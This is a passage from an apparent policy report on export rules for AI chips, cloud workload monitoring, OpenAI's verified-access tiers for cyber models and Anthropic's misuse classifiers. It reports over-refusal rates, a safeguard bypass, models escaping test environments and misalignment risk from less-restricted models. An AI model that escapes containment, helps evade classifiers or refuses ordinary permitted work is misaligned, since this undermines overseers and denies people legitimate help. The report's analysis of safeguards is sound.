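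The rule also adds up the computing power of data centres that work together as one system. It applies if a data centre later starts serving restricted customers, so a single check on the day of the sale isn't enough. Operators that were already serving restricted customers have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, with an exception for some American buyers.

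Data centres and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including checking for any direct or indirect ownership by people in the embargoed countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Providers therefore need authoritative verification of who ultimately owns a customer. Company registers provide this information unevenly, and workload analysis cannot provide it at all, because training a model for a Chinese parent company involves the same computation as training one for a Brazilian parent.

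This approach partly solves the problem of business moving abroad, because the duty still applies to chips in foreign data centres. However, the research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to a news aggregator's summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The figure is second-hand and the rule is barely two weeks old, and some of the lost business is presumably what the government meant to stop. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train models at home and use foreign data centres to run them.

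Congress may give the rule firmer legal ground. In January 2026, the House passed a bill, printed in the Congressional Record as the *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), to extend export controls explicitly to remote access. It had not become law by mid-November. Freshfields notes that the bill would let the Commerce Department decide which chips, countries and uses to restrict. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, supports the bill but argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

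Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, is less strict. It would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), though providers would still have to decide what looks suspicious.

### Renting through somebody else

Restricted companies have obtained computing power indirectly for years, often without breaking any law. In March 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that iFlytek, a Chinese voice-recognition company on the US Entity List since 2019, was renting access to Nvidia's A100 chips. Chinese companies on the list were also buying chips through subsidiaries, which sellers would miss if they only compared names.

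Reuters found a similar pattern in August 2024, when it reviewed more than 50 Chinese public tender documents. At least 11 Chinese organisations had sought access to restricted American technology or cloud services. Four named Amazon's cloud business as the provider but bought the service through Chinese intermediaries. One buyer, Shenzhen University, paid about $28,000 for access to cloud servers with A100 and H100 chips. Amazon said it complied with US law, which did not then forbid such rentals. Reuters had the buyers' documents but not Amazon's, so it is unclear whether Amazon knew who the intermediaries' customers were.

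In November 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* traced a much larger arrangement, involving about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. They went from Nvidia to the server maker Aivres, then to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat, which installed them in Jakarta to provide computing power for INF Tech, an AI start-up in Shanghai. Aivres is partly owned by Inspur, a Chinese group on the Entity List. The arrangement was legal at the time, and nobody had to use a false name. The chips have several times the computing power that now triggers a licence, so under the rule of November 2026 the location of the user's headquarters would affect whether a licence was needed.

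These three cases are weak evidence about whether identity checks work, because a perfect check would have confirmed a real customer with a legal order. The government lacked a rule that made the final user's nationality relevant. Now that such a rule exists, companies that want to hide their ownership have a reason to lie to data centres, and there is little evidence so far about how often they would succeed.

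The case of Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, comes closer to testing that. It supplies Chinese companies with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, including some in Malaysia. US authorities also suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China itself, which would have broken export law even before November 2026. The account in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives this sequence from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments:

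| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation into Megaspeed |
| May 2025 | It asks Nvidia for records of sales to the company |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents and Singapore police make on-site checks |
| Afterwards | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |

Singapore's government has separately confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia. The published statements don't show what Nvidia knew about Megaspeed's customers when it made the sales, or what the inspectors found, and no court has decided the case. Still, Nvidia stopped selling only after the government had asked for its records, so its own checks had not ended the relationship by then.

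Physical diversion of chips limits what any check on renters can achieve, because whoever uses the diverted chips doesn't need a cloud account. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China.

### Telling training from other work

A provider could also monitor workloads to check whether customers are using the chips as they said they would. This relies on measurements that data centres already collect of how hard each chip is working, how much power and memory it uses, and how much data passes between chips. These measurements tend to differ between kinds of work.

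| Work | Chips working together | Data passing between chips | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a large model | Hundreds to many thousands | Heavy and regular | Near full load for weeks, with short pauses to save progress |
| Answering users' requests with a finished model | Usually small groups | Heavy within a group, light between groups | Rises and falls with demand |
| Scientific simulation | From a few to thousands | Often heavy | Steady, with more high-precision arithmetic |
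| Mining cryptocurrency | Any number, each working alone | Almost none | Constant full load |

The easiest signal to use is size. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, of whom 200 rent more than 1,000 AI chips at once. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest customers would produce about 1,000 false alarms if run on everyone, but only two if run on the large renters. Staff could also phone all 200 of them. The rarity of real cases is therefore less of a problem for a provider looking for very large training runs than for a developer screening millions of short requests, who has no comparable way to shorten the list.

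The size filter is much less useful against small projects, such as biological models that need little computing to train. A provider would have to find these among thousands of similar-looking ordinary jobs. The measurements can't separate them, because they show how a job uses the chips, not what data it trains on. A model that predicts which proteins are toxic may produce much the same measurements as one that predicts which proteins work well in washing powder.

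Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that providers could use such high-level data to tell training from other work and to estimate how much computing a customer has used, without reading the customer's files. They consider the method promising but say it needs more research. A provider could use it to check a customer's declaration. If the engineer says that she will run a customer-service chatbot, and 800 chips then exchange data at full load for six weeks, the provider has a reason to ask what changed.

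Published tests have covered narrower tasks, such as identifying the type of neural network running on a chip. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provides recordings of chip use from a university computing cluster running known types of network. Simple methods identified the type correctly for most samples from about a minute of measurements, so chip measurements do contain information about the workload.

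That result is far from a dependable detector. The researchers wanted to help computing centres run efficiently, and the centres' users had no reason to disguise their jobs, which were small by the standards of frontier training. Every sample also belonged to one of the listed types, the closed world that Sommer and Paxson warned about. High accuracy in that setting does not establish the false-positive rate for a commercial cloud, where customers run work that nobody has labelled.

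Developers increasingly train a model by having it produce many answers, grading them and adjusting the model accordingly. Much of the computing goes into producing answers, so this kind of training can resemble ordinary service to users, and a detector trained on older runs may miss it.

Stronger methods are still proposals. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests that chips could occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could later check a sample of the chips and ask the developer to show that its account of the training matches the snapshots. This would give much better evidence than power readings, but it would require the chip owners' cooperation and changes to the chips' software or design. Shavit also assumes that inspectors know where the chips are.

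When a customer spreads a project over several cloud providers, no single provider can see all of it. In 2024 Prime Intellect organised the training of a model with 10 billion parameters on machines across three continents, so training no longer has to happen in one place. That model was small, and slow connections between sites still make distributed training harder. But a customer can be hard to follow even without training across providers, because it can do one stage of a project with one provider and the next with another, for ordinary reasons such as price.

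The rule of November 2026 adds up use across linked data centres, but it does not show an operator what its customer rents from an unrelated competitor. Someone would have to match customers' identities across operators and combine the records, as Seltzer and colleagues propose for DNA. The reports required under the 2024 proposal could have given the Commerce Department some of this information. No such system operates publicly for cloud computing, and there are no published error rates for one.

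### What miners and free trials have shown

Cloud providers have long experience with one kind of unwanted work, cryptocurrency mining. Mining earns money by repeating simple calculations, so it is profitable for anyone who can make somebody else pay for the computing. Google reported in its *Threat Horizons* bulletin of November 2021 that attackers had used 86% of 50 recently compromised accounts or machines on its cloud for mining. Checking the customer's identity again would not have caught these attackers, because the customer was genuine. A sudden change from the customer's usual activity is a better clue.

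Cryptocurrency miners can also use free trials instead of stealing accounts. In January 2023 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a group that had created more than 130,000 accounts across several cloud services to use their free or unpaid computing power. Each account used only a little, so none had to stand out. Heroku, one of the hosting companies affected, had already withdrawn its free plans in November 2022, citing the effort its staff spent on fraud and abuse, and honest students and hobbyists lost access to those plans as well.

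Larger customers have also cheated. In 2021, a Nebraska man obtained more than $3.5 million of computing from two providers and used it to mine cryptocurrency worth nearly $1 million. He opened accounts in the names of companies he had set up and persuaded the providers to give him more computing power and more time to pay. They noticed something odd and asked about his usage and unpaid bills, but accepted his evasive answers for months. The US Justice Department prosecuted him, and a court sentenced him in 2025 to a year and a day in prison. Identification helped prosecutors but did little to limit the loss.

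These figures include only discovered cases, so they don't measure the share of mining that providers caught. In 2023 Google offered some customers up to $1 million towards their bills if its paid security service failed to detect a mining attack. The offer suggests that Google expected to miss few costly attacks, but the service's sensitivity and false-positive rate can't be calculated from it.

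Mining is also easier to detect than dangerous AI training. Its calculations are repetitive and well known, and providers learn which of their guesses were right because cheated customers complain about their bills and the provider loses money on fraudulent trial accounts and unpaid contracts. Providers can use this feedback to improve their detectors. If a customer trains a harmful model and pays on time, the provider may never learn that it made a mistake, just as banks rarely hear which of their reports were useful.

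Mistakenly stopping a large customer also costs more. Stopping a free account that was running a student's homework is a nuisance, but stopping 1,000 chips in the middle of an honest training run wastes $2,000 an hour at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, and a company with a product to release may lose far more from the delay. A provider therefore has good reason to question a large customer before cutting them off, but how useful the answers are depends on the records it can check them against.

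## Frontier models: access tiers for verified users

An AI developer can read every request a customer sends, which a cloud provider usually can't, but a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code. The request could come from a programmer who plans to fix the code, or from a thief who stole it and wants to attack the company that uses it. If the model refuses such requests because answering may help a thief, it also turns away the programmer.

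OpenAI uses access tiers, which are levels of model capability or permissiveness available only to users who meet set conditions. Everyone starts with the standard safeguards, and OpenAI relaxes some of them for customers who prove their identity and describe their security work.

### From an ID check to a vetted defender

OpenAI at first checked only customers' identity. In April 2025 it introduced Verified Organization status for API customers, saying that a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its rules. Someone at the organisation had to show a government ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts*. Verified organisations got access to more advanced models but still had to follow the usual rules against misuse.

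Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called OpenAI's verification of organisations a "baby step". OpenAI verified the organisation but not each person using its account, and Litan pointed out that criminals can hijack a login after a genuine user has passed the check.

The current requirements, in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, are stricter. A person may have to photograph an original, unexpired ID and take a selfie, and can verify only one account or organisation. OpenAI does not accept student cards or company badges as proof of identity. A business may have to give its legal name, a registration or tax number and official documents, which OpenAI can compare with government records.

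Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI launched in February 2026, also considered users' purposes. Individuals who passed an automated identity check met fewer refusals in security work. Researchers and teams who needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme. Members still could not use the models to steal data, create or spread malware, or test systems destructively or without permission.

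In April OpenAI added further access tiers. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest tier, a model trained to refuse fewer requests and to analyse compiled software without the source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI at first gave the model only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

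OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives two examples of how responses differed by access tier. A user asked for working attack code for a published software flaw. Defenders use such code to check that a repair has worked. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer tools, while the same model with Trusted Access wrote the code. The user then asked for the attack to be run against a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined, but the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tool.

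The second request didn't show whether the user owned the website. Professional testers break into systems with the owner's permission, but their work otherwise looks the same as an attacker's. OpenAI can check beforehand that a customer is a security company, but that doesn't show whether the customer has permission to test each new target. OpenAI handles this with monitoring, restrictions on approved uses and legal attestations, and it makes customers responsible for staying within the scope it approved.

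### The tiers at the end of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI reorganised the programme under the name Daybreak, with a broad tier called Blue and a narrower one called Red. In November it added GPT-6 Cyber, which requires separate approval. The table is based on OpenAI's help page on Daybreak and its article on common problems.

| Tier | What the customer must show | What it opens | What stays blocked |
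|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | An account, plus ID or business documents for some products | The main models with normal safeguards | Most requests for advanced attack techniques |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals: a paid plan, proof of identity, an age of at least 18 and a physical security key. Organisations: an application that an administrator submits | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models | Most advanced attack techniques. The newest models keep normal safeguards |
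| Daybreak Red | A business or enterprise with separate approval | Fewer refusals on the newest main models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber | Some high-risk requests, and any work on systems without the owner's permission |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red approval, a further approval for this model and a security set-up that OpenAI has verified | GPT-6 Cyber | As for Red |

For Blue and Red, OpenAI may ask about an applicant's organisation, its security skills and the defensive work it plans to do. This legitimacy check is similar to the one a DNA supplier makes when an order contains a sequence of concern. Paying more doesn't guarantee approval. Members must not resell their access, lend it to others or build it into a product for their own customers.

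Organisations also choose which staff can use Daybreak. The relaxed safeguards are off until an administrator switches them on for particular people or projects. OpenAI therefore verifies the employer and depends on it to know its employees, which is a form of institutional vouching. The employer is better placed than OpenAI to notice that someone has changed jobs.

The refusal figures in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) show how much depends on these checks. OpenAI gave its models advanced security requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack, and counted how often they responded.

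| Model and tier | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue barely changes the result because it removes only the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model itself still refuses most requests of this kind. Blue is meant for more ordinary defensive work, which this test didn't cover. For Red customers the refusals almost disappear, which is what honest testers wanted. But a vetting mistake is far more serious for Red than for the lower tiers, because an impostor with Red access would receive answers to about 950 of every 1,000 such requests, compared with 15 in the standard tier.

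Vetting users also does not protect against a model that goes beyond what the user asked for. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber after a summer in which AI models had broken out of their test environments, and that it trained the model to be more cautious about users' intent.

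### The passkey rule

A verified account is more useful to a thief than an ordinary one, since whoever controls it gets the owner's privileges. OpenAI responded by requiring members to protect their accounts with passkeys. A passkey replaces a password with a secret key that stays on the user's device. At login, the device proves that it has the key without sending it, so a fake website can't collect it.

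From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individuals who used its most permissive models to switch on a setting called Advanced Account Security, which accepted passkeys stored in software, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login system resisted phishing. In July OpenAI tightened the rule, announcing that every individual member would need a passkey on a physical security key from 1 September. Yubico (2026), which makes such keys, reported that the requirement began on that day.

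The later version of OpenAI's troubleshooting article gives individuals already in the programme until 1 October 2026 to comply or lose their access. An earlier version also gave 1 September as the deadline.

The setting disables passwords, login codes sent by text or email, and account recovery by email. At least one of the user's passkeys must be stored on a certified physical key that can't be copied, so a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager isn't enough. A user who loses a key can sign in with another, or enter a recovery code and wait 48 hours. A user who loses all their keys and codes may lose the account permanently, because OpenAI's support staff can't reset it. A member who stops meeting the requirements returns to the standard tier and may have to prove their identity again.

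Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes identity proofing, which happens once, from the passkey, which protects the account at every later login. The passkey does not test the holder's purpose. A criminal who passed the identity check with genuine documents can also buy a security key, and an honest member who later decides to misuse the model already has one.

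Yubico argues that physical keys disrupt the trade in stolen accounts. That is plausible, because a thief in another country can no longer log in with a stolen password alone, but Yubico profits from the rule requiring keys and offers no figures. The rule does less against members who share access willingly, since they can hand over the key too.

### Anthropic's hand-picked organisations

Anthropic began with a much shorter list of customers. In April 2026 it held back its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of a leap in hacking ability. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The research institute Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how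 much better the model was at finding them.

Hand-picking works well for a small group of established organisations, because a developer that approaches a company it already knows has little reason to fear an invented identity. However, the developer may never consider a capable but obscure team. An application process like OpenAI's lets such a team come forward, but impostors can also apply.

In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use, with software safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI has also used both approaches. It delayed its Astra model after safety tests found critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Individuals with Blue access now get Astra only with the standard safeguards.

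### What is known about the results

OpenAI has not said how many people it has admitted. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) set a target of expanding to "thousands of verified individual defenders and hundreds of teams". OpenAI's launch posts of February, April, May and August 2026 give no totals for applications, rejections or removals.

They also don't report how many verified users OpenAI has caught misusing its models. Without that number, outsiders can't estimate the vetting's false-negative rate. A published count would include only the misuse that OpenAI noticed, but it would show whether verified accounts cause fewer problems than ordinary ones, the main assumption behind the tiers.

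More is publicly known about the burden on honest users. Axios reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models. OpenAI says security researchers met persistent refusals even with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model it had trained to refuse less. It also warns members of Blue and Red that some safeguards will still block them.

Other complaints come from customers who passed a check but still didn't get the access they needed. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a customer describes passing the identity check run by Persona, a verification company, and still being denied access, without an explanation or a second attempt. In the thread *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, another customer had verified a personal account and then couldn't verify the business account that needed the newest models. Someone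 suggested waiting 90 days or using an ID that had not already verified another organisation. The limit on each ID makes it harder for one person to verify many accounts, but it had also blocked an honest business owner.

Two posts can't show how common these problems are. OpenAI's help pages describe verification as only one part of eligibility, which confirms that the problems can happen. The earlier version of the Daybreak article ruled out retries and appeals. The later version allows a second attempt when the system offers it, but support staff still can't overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it.

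OpenAI has also admitted a technical fault in its verification process. It corrected the fault, removed Blue access from the people affected and invited them to reapply under the current requirements, without promising to readmit them. It apologised but did not say how many people were affected or whether any of them should not have been given access.

The benefits are easier to see, although the evidence comes mostly from OpenAI and its partners. SpecterOps, a security company with early access, says that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI's own researchers used the model to find a serious flaw in the Chrome browser, which Google has since fixed. These results show that the model is useful to defenders, and it would presumably be useful to a criminal with the same access.

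### Who counts as a defender

One objection to these schemes is that a private company decides who may use some of the best tools for protecting computers. OpenAI anticipated this in its April post, writing that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised to use clear, objective criteria, such as strong identity checks, and to increasingly automate them.

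OpenAI's published criteria only partly fulfil that promise. A passport check is objective, but OpenAI also weighs "risk considerations" and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity field. Applicants can't tell how it measures either of these, and the second seems likely to favour large and well-known organisations. Banks and American DNA suppliers apply checks that the government has at least partly defined, whereas OpenAI sets its own criteria, decides who meets them and handles the complaints.

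Even so, a developer that refused to judge its customers would have to give them all the same model. A strict model would deny defenders help that attackers might find elsewhere, and a permissive one would help attackers too. The stronger criticism is about how OpenAI decides whom to accept. OpenAI could answer much of it by giving reasons for refusals, allowing appeals to someone who can change the result, and publishing how many applicants it accepts by country and size of organisation.

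Small teams and independent researchers have good reason to complain. Individuals can't currently apply for Red, though OpenAI has made a few exceptions, and the newest models keep their standard safeguards for individuals with Blue access. A skilled researcher working alone may therefore get less help than an average employee of a large security firm. OpenAI argues that more permissive models need tighter control, and a company does have more to lose from breaking a contract and can supervise its staff. These are reasons to expect companies to behave well on average, but they are little help in judging a particular researcher.

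Daybreak isn't available in every region, and applicants need an ID from a country that OpenAI supports. OpenAI is also tightening restrictions on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions, according to *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* from the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the passkey standard. These restrictions may keep out some hackers working for hostile governments, but they also exclude the hospitals and banks that those hackers attack in the same countries.

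OpenAI's main response to the exclusion of some defenders is to reach them through partner companies. In August it expanded a partner programme that includes Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the partners use the models on their customers' behalf without giving them access. This avoids the weakness of DNA resellers, who pass the product on to people the manufacturer never sees. The programme helps organisations that can afford a security firm, but not independent researchers who want to do the work themselves.

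In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services in the United States and abroad, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program* reports that OpenAI has also worked on testing and standards with government bodies in Britain, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the EU, all of which are wealthy. Yubico now sells its discounted security keys for OpenAI users in ten more countries, including Egypt, Malaysia and Mexico, though members can use other makers' keys.

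OpenAI predicted in February that many models with strong hacking abilities would soon be widely available, including some whose weights anyone can download, and argued that defenders should therefore be equipped first. If the prediction holds, the tiers will keep dangerous help from attackers only for a while, after which refusals will mainly affect people who obey the rules.

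## Frontier models: classifiers on requests and accounts

Most frontier model users never apply for a special tier, so the developer may know little more about them than an email address and a payment card. To protect against misuse, developers screen each request and reply with software and later review account activity. Anthropic relies heavily on this screening for Claude Fable 5 because it judged the model's hacking and biology skills too dangerous to release without it.

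### From one reply to a whole account

As a first layer of protection, developers train the model to decline dangerous requests. GPT-5.6 Sol mostly declined them even in the Daybreak Blue tier. This training sometimes fails, so separate classifiers also check the exchange.

A classifier can read the user's prompt, the model's reply, or both. Anthropic's first system used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its replacement, an exchange classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt as the model generates it. Testers found serious weaknesses in it about half as often per attempt as in the first system, but it cost 50% more to run.

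To reduce the computing needed, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates whether an exchange is harmful from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probe adds almost no computing because the model has to produce these numbers anyway. In a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of requests to a larger classifier, and the two together refused 0.05% of all requests. The probe can be oversensitive because its false alarms lead only to another check. The whole system needs about one-fortieth of the computing that the exchange classifier did.

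Anthropic still uses this design. Its *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Fable 5.1, describes a probe that screens all traffic for hacking and a language model that helps decide what to block. OpenAI's system also has two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier picks out exchanges on topics such as biology, and a slower one examines them.

The last layer reviews accounts over time. Anthropic's version, called offline monitoring, looks for patterns of misuse after the event. Suppose an honest customer sends 1,000 requests a month and a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of them at random. She will get one false flag every two months on average, and practically never ten in one month. An account with ten flags therefore deserves a closer look. But false flags fall repeatedly on people like the virologist whose ordinary work keeps triggering a classifier, and a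 reviewer who sees only the flags can't tell her from an attacker.

### What happens after a flag

Anthropic reroutes flagged Fable 5 requests to another model instead of simply refusing them. When the classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers and the user receives a notice. Since August, Claude Opus 5 has answered the flagged biology questions.

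Anthropic argues that an answer from a slightly weaker model is far better than no answer, which is true for most honest users. Rerouting also limits what an attacker can gain. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks when the classifiers are on, because the classifiers fire so consistently. A false alarm also does less harm when the user still gets an answer, so the developer can set a lower threshold.

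A developer can also warn a user or suspend an account, though suspending people after a single flag would mostly shut out honest customers.

Fable 5 also launched with safeguards against requests to help develop frontier AI models, and users could not see when these took effect. After complaints, Anthropic made them visible and apologised, telling Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". Users who don't know that a safeguard has changed their answer can't report a mistake or look for help elsewhere, and they may trust an answer that the safeguard has made worse. However, according to a company post reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, visible safeguards are easier to work around, so Anthropic expected more false positives until it had improved the classifiers.

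### Counting the honest requests that classifiers stop

Anthropic has published several figures, which measure different things. The first comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper that introduced its original system.

| System | What Anthropic counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifiers, 2025 | Extra refusals in 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Successor, December 2025 | Refused requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05% |
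| Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | Sessions in which the classifiers fired | Under 5% |
| Fable 5.1 *without* its classifiers, September 2026 | Refusals of harmless test questions on sensitive subjects | 0% through the API, 0.34% on Claude.ai |

The first three rates come from real traffic, so they include any harmful requests that the system rightly refused. If 10 in every million requests were harmful and the December system caught them all, 490 of its 500 refusals per million would still be wrong.

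The last rate comes from harmless prompts covering 16 policy areas in seven languages, and it measures only the model's own refusals. Classifiers can also block a biologist's requests to Fable 5.1, so she may be blocked more often than the 0% rate suggests.

A rate per request can also look much smaller than the share of users it affects. At an error rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 20 requests a day has a 1% chance of a wrongful refusal on any given day. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be 26% over a month and 97% over a year. In practice the errors cluster. If they all fell on the 1% of requests that concerned biology, 5% of those requests would be refused, and users who asked about other subjects would be unaffected.

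A classifier that fires on 0.1% of requests will fire in about 5% of sessions if each session contains 50 requests. Fable 5's figure of under 5% is per session, so it doesn't mean that its classifiers fire a hundred times as often as the December system did.

Fable 5's classifiers cover far more subjects. Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It decided this was no longer enough, partly because well-resourced attackers might use its models for risky research. At launch, Fable 5 passed almost all biology questions to the weaker model. Anthropic knew this would include many harmless questions, but waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

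In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a replacement classifier. With advice from outside experts, staff had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate permitted from restricted content, then used it to produce new training data and retrain the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology-related rerouting by about 85%. Someone asking about lab results or homework might now be rerouted three times a week instead of 20. Virologists gained much less, because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

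### Two independent tests on biology

*RefusalBench* (2026) reports that developers compete to claim the fewest mistaken refusals, but that no shared evidence supports those claims for scientific work. Two other benchmarks, published in July 2026, measured both mistaken refusals and failures to refuse.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built *BioTIER* from 542 questions handwritten by 15 specialists. A model should refuse to answer 398 of them for the general public, though 149 of those would be suitable to answer for verified researchers. It should answer the other 144, some of which cover harmless aspects of dangerous subjects. The researchers put every question to 52 models from ten developers, ten times each. Three smaller AI models then judged by majority vote whether each answer contained what the question asked for. The researchers did not check whether the answers were correct,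 so the test measures what a model is willing to discuss, not how much it would help an attacker.

The models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the dangerous questions. Most answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Its mistakes were mostly on questions close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous, so the trade-off between answering dangerous questions and refusing harmless ones was limited. One theme, which the researchers do not name, accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous questions that the four strictest models answered.

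The researchers tested four of the models again on 2 July, only weeks after the first run. The table shows the share of dangerous questions each model refused.

| Model | First test | July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 45% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

Gemini's improvement coincided with a new filter outside the model. None of the four changed by more than about two percentage points on the harmless questions, so Google made Gemini stricter with almost no extra false alarms, at least on this test. The other changes show that published scores can quickly go out of date.

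The second benchmark, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), tests AI agents on longer tasks. It includes 61 routine tasks adapted from published research, such as designing molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as antivenom researchers do. Another 46 tasks are fictional and hide a hazard that only careful analysis of the attached data would reveal. The study tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that let it use tools and files, running each combination three times on every task.

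Depending on the combination, the agents refused 7–74% of the routine tasks and 1–62% of those with a hidden hazard. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Combinations that refused many routine tasks also refused many hazardous ones (the correlation was 0.91), which suggests that the same thing triggered both kinds of refusal. The researchers think it was the wording. Routine tasks often contained words such as "pathogen", while the writers of the hidden-hazard tasks had avoided obvious warning signs.

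Most refusals came from the developers' filters before the model started. GPT-5.5's filter stopped 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. The researchers then asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok identified 14.5–19.6% of the hidden hazards this way, compared with 13% before. Wintermute and colleagues see this as a sign that reasoning about the biology could improve detection, but the filters left them few cases to judge it by. GPT-5.5 itself also rejected 20% of the routine tasks, up from 4%.

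GPT-5.5 answered at least 98% of *BioTIER*'s harmless questions but, with its filter, refused 44% of the routine tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal*. *BioTIER* uses single questions, while the *BioSecBench-Refusal* tasks are closer to a scientist's daily work, with data files, specialist vocabulary and several steps, any of which can trigger a refusal. The second result is probably the better guide for a professional biologist, though Wintermute and colleagues stress that their routine tasks are not perfectly safe and a cautious developer might reasonably refuse some. Neither paper tested Fable 5.

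### What the false alarms cost researchers

Security and biology specialists lose the most, and much of that loss is deliberate. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign. The second, "high-risk dual use", includes penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems), bug bounties and writing code that exploits a flaw. Anthropic acknowledges that this is everyday work for security professionals, but it built Fable 5 to block it until the company had better ways to limit access to people it could trust. The classifier is therefore following its rules when it blocks an honest penetration tester.

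Anthropic also adds what it calls a safety margin by having the classifiers block some probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. This margin can grow suddenly. In June, Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier in response. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

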